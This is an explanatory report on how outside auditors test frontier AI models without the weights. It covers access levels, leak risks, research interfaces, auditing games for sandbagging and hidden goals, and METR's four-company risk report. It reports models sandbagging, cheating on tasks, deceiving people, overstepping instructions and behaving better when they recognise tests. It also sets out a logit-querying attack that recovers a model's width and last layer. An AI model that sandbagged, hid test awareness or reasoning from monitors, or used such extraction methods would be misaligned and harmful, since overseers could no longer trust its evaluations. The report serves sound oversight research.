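# How outside auditors can examine AI models without obtaining the weights

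## What auditors need to see and what developers want to protect

In an external AI audit, an outside person or body (the auditor) examines an AI model or the company that trains and holds it (the developer). Whoever acts on the findings, such as a regulator, is the overseer. Auditors have mostly tested models around the time of their public release. A newer concern is internal use, meaning a developer's own use of its models, released or not, including for AI research. Internal use leaves few traces outside the company, so overseers depend on the developer to give someone access.

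Developers object to giving outsiders access because their models are expensive, competitors and foreign governments would like to have them, and every outsider with access adds to the risk of a leak. Engineers, auditors and some developers have responded with special interfaces for auditors, secure reading rooms, work on the developer's premises, hardware that hides each side's secrets from the other, and cryptographic proofs. How much each of these helps depends on what the auditor needs to see and which secret the developer wants to keep.

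### What a model consists of

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a long series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with other numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model, using a program that adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions fit an enormous body of text. After training, the weights stay the same for every user. The intermediate numbers that each layer produces are called activations, and they change with the input.

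The last layer gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token that could come next. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling rule then picks a token, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Many models write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers may show outsiders only a summary of it.

An auditor can learn different things from a model's outputs, token probabilities and activations. To estimate how likely the model is to give a particular dangerous answer, an auditor with only outputs has to ask thousands of times and count how often that answer appears. An auditor with token probabilities can calculate the likelihood directly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. Activations may also hold information that never reaches the output.

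A thief would want the weights most of all. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the finished weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs the architecture (the layout of the model's layers), which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can then run the model without restrictions or monitoring, since the developer's filters and account bans work only on the developer's own servers. Further training on a small number of harmful examples can also undo much of the model's safety training. The developer cannot recall stolen weights, because anyone with a copy can make more. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two,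 in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes auditors' access to a model using terms adapted from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets the auditor read and change the model's internals: weights, activations, and gradients. Gradients measure how a small change in a weight or an input would alter the result. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as outputs with token probabilities.

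Outside-the-box access covers the developer's records rather than the model. These include source code, training data, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. This access can also include help from the developer's staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) relies on this kind of access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR, an independent evaluator, a private version of the risk report and extensive other unpublished data.

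Casper and colleagues also listed the audit techniques that each kind of access permits. With black-box access, an auditor can ask test questions and try to provoke bad behaviour, by hand or by automated search. Token probabilities let the auditor steer that search. In their scheme, an auditor needs more access than this to run gradient-based attacks, study internal mechanisms or fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). Even full access to the model does not let an auditor check the training data or the developer's methods.

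Casper and colleagues describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor can use every technique that full white-box access allows, but cannot copy the weights. If engineers can build such an interface, most of the conflict over weights would be resolved. Casper and colleagues considered it an open research problem to make one comprehensive, flexible and secure at the same time.

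Their example of what deeper access adds is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. An auditor with black-box access can hold many conversations, some as a conservative and some as a liberal, and look for slanted answers. Finding none proves little, because the next conversation might produce one. An auditor who can read the model's activations can train a classifier to predict from them the politics the user has revealed. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics internally and so can't pander to them. This is stronger evidence against sycophancy than any number of conversations without slanted answers.

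Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, put more trust in black-box tests. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well. They argue that models with the same training data, or the same architecture, can behave quite differently, so documents about how a developer built a model only suggest how it will behave, while the finished model's outputs are direct evidence. Black-box tests also expose less, and auditors can reuse them on different models. Cen and Alur nonetheless treat black-box access as a minimum, and they grant that an auditor cannot learn from it what the developer intends or whether the developer follows good practice. This is a serious limitation for questions about internal use.

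In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) defined three levels of external access, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to work. They did so because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

Access Level 1 (AL1) combines minimal information with a broader form of black-box access than usual. It includes the raw chain of thought and a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An auditor at AL1 can ask the helpful-only version for help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, then read its reasoning to judge whether a poor answer comes from inability or from holding back.

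AL2 adds grey-box access and fuller information. The auditor sees token probabilities and the verdicts of the safety filters, controls the sampling rule, and can fine-tune the model on data of the auditor's choosing. A typical task is to fine-tune the model on hacking problems and see how far its performance rises, which gives a more reliable upper limit on its ability than prompting does. (Casper and colleagues had classed fine-tuning as a white-box technique. The later scheme counts ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box.)

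At AL3 the auditor has white-box access and comprehensive information, including full internal test reports. The auditor can, for example, train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, but that AL2 was "clearly within reach" for developers. They set a minimum of 20 business days for the first two levels and more for AL3, whereas the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

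Charnock and colleagues built these levels for tests of dangerous capabilities, so they are less useful for questions about internal use. On that subject, even AL3 includes only the developer's rules against unauthorised access by employees, with no record of what authorised employees do with the model.

### The confidentiality objection

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the fullest account of what could go wrong. The paper, written for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on 39 experts from developers, auditing organisations, government and cybersecurity. Google funded the project and has its own models to protect.

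Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of outside access into seven categories. Model theft means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which is training a new model on large numbers of the old one's outputs. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training methods to build something similar. Model manipulation means making lasting changes to the model, such as by poisoning its training data or planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A jailbreak or safety bypass gets round the safeguards without changing the model. Accidental exposure can happen without an adversary. Credential compromise means an attacker steals the auditor's login, and access persistence means the login still works after the audit is over. Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of these seven.

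In its strongest form, the objection to outside access is that auditors need to see the same non-public information that thieves want, so every step that improves the audit also increases the opportunity for theft. The developer can guard its own servers but not the auditor's passwords and laptops. In August 2025, for example, Google's threat analysts reported that attackers had stolen access tokens from an outside chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and had used them to take large volumes of customer data. Charnock and colleagues point out that even honest auditors who review several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and that an auditor's notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards would be valuable to an attacker. Granting too much access is also harder to correct than granting too little, since a developer can always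 add access later but can never take back a leaked file.

Hurel and colleagues then rated each type of access for each risk. A high rating means that the access is a primary route to the harm, and that an attacker without it would find the harm much harder to cause. The high ratings are as follows.

| What the auditor can reach | Risks with a high rating |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Jailbreak or safety bypass |
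| Model internals, to read | Model theft; accidental exposure |
| Model internals, to change | Model manipulation; jailbreak or safety bypass; weaponisation; access persistence |
| Configuration, such as hidden instructions to the model | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction; accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and software environment | Access persistence |
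| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise; access persistence |

The ability to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous type of access to give an auditor. Queries and evaluation results rank as the least dangerous overall, though every type of access carries some risk. Stolen logins and access left open too long make all the other risks worse, whatever the audit is about.

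An auditor with black-box access adds little to the risk of model theft that a developer already takes by selling queries to the public. Hurel and colleagues rate that risk as medium for plain queries. They cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale automated querying.

There is little evidence about auditors in particular. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Their real cases mostly involve people other than auditors, such as a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets. The closest case is Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on the file-sharing network BitTorrent after Meta sent it to approved outside researchers in February 2023. But Meta had given those researchers the weights, whereas auditors can use an interface or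 a secure environment without being given them. Casper and colleagues suspect that employees are more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because developers regularly hire each other's staff.

The RUSI analysis covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not regulators or law enforcement. A regulator may have statutory powers and duties of secrecy that a private evaluator lacks, so the RUSI ratings do not apply to regulators without adjustment.

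### Three kinds of secret

The term "trade secrets" groups together three things that need different kinds of protection: the weights, the architecture and training methods, and the company's business and research plans.

Weights are the easiest of these to protect. The files for leading models run to terabytes, and RAND notes that this size makes theft easier to detect or prevent. Most people who use a model have no need to read its weights, so the developer can put an interface in front of them and add an egress limit, a software rule on what and how much may leave the protected environment. A thief who could smuggle out one megabyte a day would need more than 2,700 years to take one terabyte. Someone also has to check what kind of numbers leave. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share, but warn that certain other outputs, such as the products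 of weights and activations, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

An egress limit does almost nothing to protect the architecture and training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes this knowledge as scattered across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call. Better methods are valuable because they reduce the need for computing power. From 2012 to 2023, the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A thief with the necessary computers and engineers could use a stolen training method to improve every model they build from then on, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, ready to run. Cen and Alur call the training procedure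 arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product.

The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalisation, dividing up knowledge so that few people hold all of it. But an auditor judging a company as a whole needs the wide view that compartmentalisation denies to most staff. That leaves the company to control which auditor reads which document, in what room, and which notes they can take away.

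Business and research plans include what a company intends to build, when, and how fast its research is moving. Technical barriers help least here, because the auditor has to understand the information to use it. Protection comes instead from the contract, trade-secret law and limits on what the auditor may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such limits can affect a published audit. METR saw Anthropic's internal evidence and published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that they cannot see most of the best evidence for its conclusions.

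### Five questions about internal use

An overseer wants answers to five questions about internal use, labeled here capability, identity, use, effect and completeness.

The familiar question is about capability, or what the model can do. Auditors can answer it by testing the model itself, though how well depends on their level of access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought.

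Auditors also need to know whether the model they examined is the one that staff use. Charnock and colleagues observe that a model can change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the tested version no longer matches the one the developer releases. When a model is used internally, there may be no release to fix the version. An auditor working through an interface sees only a model name and some outputs, and has to trust that staff use the same model under that name.

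Use covers what the developer does with the model, how much it uses the model, and what permissions the model has. A model that answers programmers' questions in a chat window poses a different risk from the same model with permission to start training runs or edit the software that monitors it. Auditors can learn about use from activity logs, permission settings, and staff, but not from the weights. In the same exercise, the four companies gave METR unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. This is outside-the-box access, and it raises the same secrecy problems as sharing methods and plans.

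Developers themselves struggle to measure how much their models speed up their research. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about model use. METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section in May and concluded that the survey results provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR faulted the survey's sample and framing, found its questions too coarse, and cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

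To check completeness, an auditor has to find out whether there are models or uses that nobody showed them. The developer chooses what to hand over, and the auditor cannot find what is missing by studying that material more closely. They would need an independent total to check it against, such as all the computing power the company used in a given month.

An audit can describe a model accurately without revealing how the developer uses its models or what else it is training. In a hypothetical case, a developer gives an auditor white-box access to a model for six weeks. The auditor fine-tunes it, probes its activations for deliberate underperformance, and correctly reports that it can do several days of a skilled programmer's work unaided but cannot plan a research project. During those six weeks, the developer's researchers switch to a newer version. They run thousands of copies of it with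 permission to launch training runs, and they finish experiments in half the usual time. The audit report covers neither this work nor a separate model that another team is training, which the auditor never hears about.

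## Interfaces that give auditors more than ordinary users get

A structured interface lets an auditor work with a model that stays on the developer's servers. The auditor sends a request, and the servers carry it out and return only the results. Public chatbots also work this way, with text as the input and output. An auditor's interface accepts more kinds of request, including small programs that read or change the model's activations while it runs.

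Bucknall and Trager (2023) proposed such interfaces, which they called "research APIs", in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another.) They reviewed published safety research and interviewed twelve researchers, some of whom had dropped projects because they could not get enough access to the most capable models. Bucknall and Trager wanted developers to give trusted researchers the minimum access each project needs, through a channel the developer controls.

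### How a request reaches the model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service funded by the US National Science Foundation, already does this for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how it handles a request:

1. The researcher writes a short program on their own computer with a software library called NNsight. The program might give the model a prompt, set three activations in one layer to a chosen value, and ask for the scores of the possible next tokens.
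2. NNsight does not run the program. It records the steps as a graph, which lists the researcher's calculations and the points where they connect to the model's own, and sends the graph to the server.
3. The server passes the graph to the machines that hold the model. A very large model takes up several machines, each holding a slice of the weights, and every machine receives the whole graph.
4. The machines run the model and carry out the researcher's calculations at the marked points.
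5. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, setting three activations makes a small Llama model produce "lie" instead of "truth".

Many researchers can share one running copy of a model, because each change lasts only as long as the request that made it. Garçon, an older tool inside Anthropic, let researchers run any code, so each needed a separate copy. A graph could also help a developer protect its weights, because the server has the full list of calculations before it runs any of them and could reject a request that would copy out the weights.

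All of NDIF's models are open, so it has not had to prove that it can keep weights secret. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it is technically feasible for companies to offer the same service without revealing their weights. A company would have to add its own rules on which values a request may save.

### What an interface can expose

The developer chooses which requests to accept. These are the main options:

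| Feature | What the auditor sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | Ordinary prompts | Answers that the public version would refuse or block |
| Raw chain of thought | Ordinary prompts | The full reasoning text, where the public may see a summary |
| Token probabilities | A prompt, sometimes with a possible answer to score | The probability of each token |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples and settings | Use of a retrained copy, which stays on the developer's servers |
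| Reading activations | A prompt and a choice of layers | The activations, or a result calculated from them |
| Steering | A prompt and numbers to add to the activations | The altered model's answers |

Bucknall and Trager also asked developers to tell researchers which model they are using, keep old versions available, and give basic facts about size and training. They describe an author who attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then learned after publication that the developer had not used that method on the model.

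Stable, named versions let the auditor say exactly which version the results describe, even if it is unreleased, like those METR tested at four companies. But they do not prove that the model being tested is the named version, or show how staff use the model.

### What auditors found with each kind of access

Researchers compare audit methods by playing auditing games, in which one group prepares a model with a hidden goal or habit and another group tries to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported the best-known game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Four teams examined a model whose secret aim was to exploit the biases of the reward model, a program that scores answers during training. Three teams found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

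*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) describes a similar model built from open weights. In the original game, asking the model to write the user's next message exposed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to complete a description of an assistant's odd behaviour did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both methods failed almost every time. The new model's activations did contain a pattern that appeared when it was acting on its hidden aim, but no team played the game with this version, so it is unclear whether the pattern would have led anyone to that aim.

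The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a harder game with two partners. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave an auditing team five models. Two of them were sandbagging, which means performing below their real ability in tests, and three were harmless. The team worked in two phases:

| Access | Time allowed | Models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
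| Test transcripts, prompting and probes on activations | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning as well | 80 further person-hours | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the team suspected all three harmless models. The only one of the five models it declared fit for release was a sandbagger. The probes had pointed to the right model on many tasks, but the team could not confirm that the probes were measuring deception, and it relied mostly on prompting.

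After the team fine-tuned this model on a single correct solution, its scores jumped, and the team raised its estimate that the model was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. Fine-tuning would probably have identified the second sandbagger too, but the team ran out of time to try it. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, that model's score on the relevant task rose by 35 percentage points. Some harmless models also improved by about 10 points, which made them look like sandbaggers. The team still got only two answers out of five right, which is worse than chance, and a game with one team and so few models cannot give reliable detection rates.

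An auditor who only needs to know what a model can do has an easier job, because they can fine-tune the model and record the higher score whether or not it had been holding back. A single example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. The higher score can overstate ability if the example reveals the answer. For instance, a model could win at tic-tac-toe against a program that always replied the same way by copying the moves it had been shown.

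Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated auditor so they could repeat the game many times. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and tried 13 sets of tools. The auditor examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
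|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and one special way of prompting | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and steering of the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The auditors could write the opening words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, and have it continue plain text outside the chat format. These ways of prompting aren't available in an ordinary chat window, but they reveal nothing about the model's internals, so a developer could offer them at little risk.

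White-box tools did worse than the best of these methods. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on the models trained most strongly against confessing. This was partly because the automated auditor sometimes had the right evidence but missed its meaning. For example, when it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the activation tool showed features related to programming competitions, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more skilled auditor might get more out of the same tools.

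The newest study of this kind, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), is a stronger argument for fine-tuning. It used five pairs of models in which only one model of each pair had a hidden behaviour, such as leaving out warnings about danger. Ten prompting methods, each using 100 answers per model, failed to distinguish the two.

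They then trained each model on 450 open examples of the suspected behaviour, but let the training change only a small, random share of the weights. A model that already has the behaviour needs only a small adjustment to show it everywhere, while other models have to learn it from scratch. For larger models they measured the difference with a ratio:

recovered behaviour = (score after training a share of the weights) ÷ (score after training all of them)

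A value near 1 means that the small adjustment was enough. With 5% of the weights trained, all five models with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than their partners. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, the open model Qwen3.6-35B's occasional false claims to have run code. At 5%, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two others that an earlier search had not found in the model.

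The auditor has to guess what the behaviour is but does not need to know what triggers it. If too few of the weights are trained, the model learns nothing, and if too many are trained, every model learns the behaviour. Kane and colleagues say that developers could adapt existing fine-tuning services for such tests, though they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

Much of the difficulty in these games comes from concealment. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit methods on models that did not try to hide. A person working with an automated auditor caught all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. Most of the games also use planted behaviours, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that tools that help find these may not help with behaviours that arise naturally.

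### Whether black-box tests are enough

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues that black-box tests are losing their value because models increasingly recognise them. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), it cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. The model behaved better when it thought it was being tested, and an auditor who could not edit its reasoning could not have shown this.

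Reading the chain of thought is not always enough, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there. When Anthropic examined the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unstated test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to raw chains of thought, activations, fine-tuning, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer steers its model to make it less aware of tests, Apollo says evaluators should be able to apply the same steering. They should also get whatever else the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it. Apollo would benefit from these rules because it tests models for the leading developers. Its figures on unspoken awareness of being tested come from Anthropic's internal work, so they show what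 deep access can reveal but not how well outsiders would use it.

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, black-box results may not show how it would behave in practice. Apollo's evidence therefore undermines Cen and Alur's assumption that black-box results from an AI system are "guaranteed to be faithful" to its behaviour in practice. Cen and Alur, who regard black-box access as the sound minimum, contrast AI systems with a company's human recruiters, who could change their behaviour for an auditor.

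The stronger argument for black-box tests is that they are cheap enough to run continually, and the AuditBench results suggest that better prompting can help auditors more than access to internals. Auditors also don't need to look inside a model to make tests harder for it to recognise. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Its tests' average realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, although the tested model's rate of cheating did not change significantly.

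Cen and Alur suggest treating each audit as a statistical test to decide what further access it needs. The auditor states a claim, sets an acceptable error rate, and works out what evidence could settle the claim. To test a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, the auditor needs to fine-tune it, because a model may not show its full ability when it is only prompted. To test a claim that a model behaves the same in tests and in real use, the auditor needs to edit its reasoning or steer it. In results so far, fine-tuning is the most useful addition to black-box access. Access to activations is promising, but the evidence for it is less settled.

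### How outputs reveal a model's width

Even an interface that returns only probabilities reveals something about the model's design. The last layer multiplies a list of activations by a table of weights, called a matrix, to produce one score for each token in the vocabulary. The length of that list, called the model's hidden width, is usually much smaller than the number of tokens in the vocabulary, which limits the combinations of scores the model can produce.

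Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of two. If its two activations are *x* and *y*, suppose that the last layer gives token A the score *x*, token B the score *y*, token C *x* + *y*, and token D *x* − *y*. An outsider who knows none of this sends three prompts, for which the activations happen to be (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The outsider sees only the scores:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
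|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Prompt 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

The third row is twice the first row minus the second. For token A, 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. The row for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two. Only two rows are independent, so the outsider concludes that the hidden width is two. Probabilities can be used instead of raw scores, because the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their scores.

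The same reasoning applies to real models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) collected full lists of scores from an open model with a hidden width of 2,048. The number of independent lists stopped growing at almost exactly 2,048.

Commercial interfaces did not return scores for every token. OpenAI's showed the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues raised the scores of four unlikely tokens at a time until those tokens appeared in the top five, then subtracted the amount they had added. They repeated this for the whole vocabulary to rebuild the full list of scores.

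With OpenAI's permission, researchers recovered the width of its small model ada for about $1 in queries and the model's entire last layer for about $4, apart from an unknown mixing of the columns. For a version of GPT-3.5, recovering the width cost about $200, and they estimated that recovering the last layer would cost $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

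These prices are from early 2024 and for models that are now old, but the mathematics still applies to an auditor's interface. Finding ada's width of 1,024 took up to two million queries through the public interface, but would take only slightly more than 1,024 with full lists of probabilities. A query limit would keep the width secret only if it were too low for most audits.

The damage would be small. The width hints at a model's total size, but Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer, and no immediate practical use for what they had taken. An auditor who can read activations can find the width without the attack, by counting the values in the list. One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought that any interface to a model's internals would reveal the sizes of its parts. Another thought that some experiments could map what happens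 inside a model without showing the numbers. NDIF already allows something close to this, because the server can do a calculation on the activations and return only the result, such as a probe's score for each prompt. Reading the activations inside a hardware enclave is another option.

### Limits on the interface and their cost to the audit

Distillation is a greater danger than a leak of the model's width, because it copies what the model can do. Unfiltered answers and raw chains of thought would be especially useful to someone training a copy.

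Developers usually cap the number of queries to make distillation harder, since distillation needs a great many outputs. The cap also limits what an auditor can rule out. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, an auditor needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With a cap of 5,000, the chance is only 39%.

Token probabilities would let the auditor calculate the risk of a particular answer without repeated attempts, but developers often show only the few likeliest tokens. This hides the rare answers that auditors most want to know about. The developer could instead let the auditor submit a possible answer and receive its probability. That reveals much less than a full list, though someone who sent enough requests could still rebuild the list. Carlini and colleagues suggest two defenses. Developers could add random noise to the scores,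 though this would also make them less useful, and they could forbid users to raise tokens' scores and see probabilities in the same request.

Developers also log requests and search them for signs of theft. Carlini and colleagues point out that limits on each prompt work only if the provider keeps a record of everyone's queries, which is a privacy risk. In an audit, the developer can see from this record which dangers the auditor suspects and how they test for them. Auditors reveal the most when they use fine-tuning, because they have to upload examples of the suspected behaviour, as many as 450 in the experiments by Kane and colleagues.

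A developer that wanted to look good could train its next model to pass the auditor's tests without fixing the underlying problem. It could also recognise the auditor's account and send those requests to a safer version of the model. The auditor can hold some tests back for later, but every test run through the interface ends up in the developer's records.

A contract can forbid the developer's staff to read those records, but the auditor cannot check that they obey. To keep the tests secret by technical means, the auditor has to encrypt them until they reach hardware the developer cannot see into, as in a double-blind test of one of Google's Gemini models.

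## Testing unreleased models at four companies

Testing a model through an interface does not show an auditor how the company's own staff use it. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR therefore combined remote access to unreleased models with questions about how companies used them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report in May.

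The report is about AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools such as a programmer's command line. METR asked whether agents inside the four companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made these withstand a serious effort by the company to find and shut them down.

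### From private answers to a public report

Each company began by giving METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. It also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how its pace of progress was changing. METR collected some of the unpublished information through a questionnaire.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved the unpublished facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a single public report about all four. This let METR use confidential facts in its analysis before knowing which ones it could publish.

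METR designed this exercise to assess a whole company at regular intervals rather than one model at its release. It can therefore cover models that a company uses for months before release or never releases.

The companies kept the weights, but METR's staff learned other secrets, and protecting those depended on METR's own precautions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

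According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. Stealing a key to an unreleased model would have been much more serious, and is the kind of credential theft that Hurel and colleagues warned about.

### What METR tested and what companies told it

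METR's conclusions rest partly on tests and partly on the companies' own statements. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the main evidence, which also included published sources:

| Finding | Evidence from tests | Evidence from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Agents could complete some software projects that take human experts days or weeks | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended tasks | How they used agents internally |
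| Agents facing hard tasks often deceived people or overstepped their instructions | Cheating in METR's tasks | Incidents they reported privately |
| Monitors that read a model's reasoning were likely to work | Four benchmarks without written reasoning, and experiments on misleading reasoning | Training methods and monitoring systems |

The tests gave METR evidence that did not depend on anyone's description of a model. On the hardest tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article about the report. The tests also exposed weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, but made nothing in any of its four attempts, according to 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

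To learn how the companies used AI internally, METR had to rely mostly on what they told it. Google reported that staff used AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code", and OpenAI reported that such assistance was part of its daily research and development. These statements suggest heavy use, but an overseer cannot tell from them how many agents were running, what they were working on or how much computing power they used.

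Agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, and METR was not aware of any company that strictly required human oversight of what the agents did. METR did not have a complete account of each company's rules, so it could not say for certain that no company required this.

Testing a model also cannot confirm that a company has rules on access to the weights or that staff follow them. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve such access. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had none as far as the presenter knew. In a separate exercise, a METR researcher had tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, but METR had no equivalent check at the other three.

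Some of the companies' statements also affected how METR interpreted its tests. METR expected monitors to work partly because the most capable models could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down. Such a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can complete before producing the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A developer could design a model that carries those results forward as activations instead, and a monitor that reads only text would miss them.

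METR based this judgement on information about the models' architecture. It could also check whether the models did worse on benchmarks when they were not allowed to reason in writing.

The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Training a model to write acceptable reasoning could teach it to hide its aims. METR would have found this statement harder to check from outside, because a model that had learned to write innocent-looking reasoning would probably also do so in METR's tests.

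METR also depended on the companies to identify their most capable models. Readers of the report know less than METR did, because METR did not disclose whether certain models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, were among those it tested.

### From a checklist to a questionnaire

METR had used a narrower set of questions in 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. It gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about factors that could make the test results misleading. For example, a low score may not reflect a model's real ability if the model is deliberately underperforming, and the developer knows things about its training that an outside tester does not. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in both the measured capabilities and the results of monitoring the model's reasoning.

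Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that the published evaluation left out some details of the checklist and its specific language, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Readers still need the wording to judge how much a company has promised. For example, the companies later said they had not "intentionally" trained reasoning to look legible, but training may still have had this effect by accident.

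The questionnaire for the *Frontier Risk Report* extended this approach from one model to a company's internal use of AI. METR reused it when evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI updated its answers on the questionnaire's key claims and gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought and to a version with fewer safeguards.

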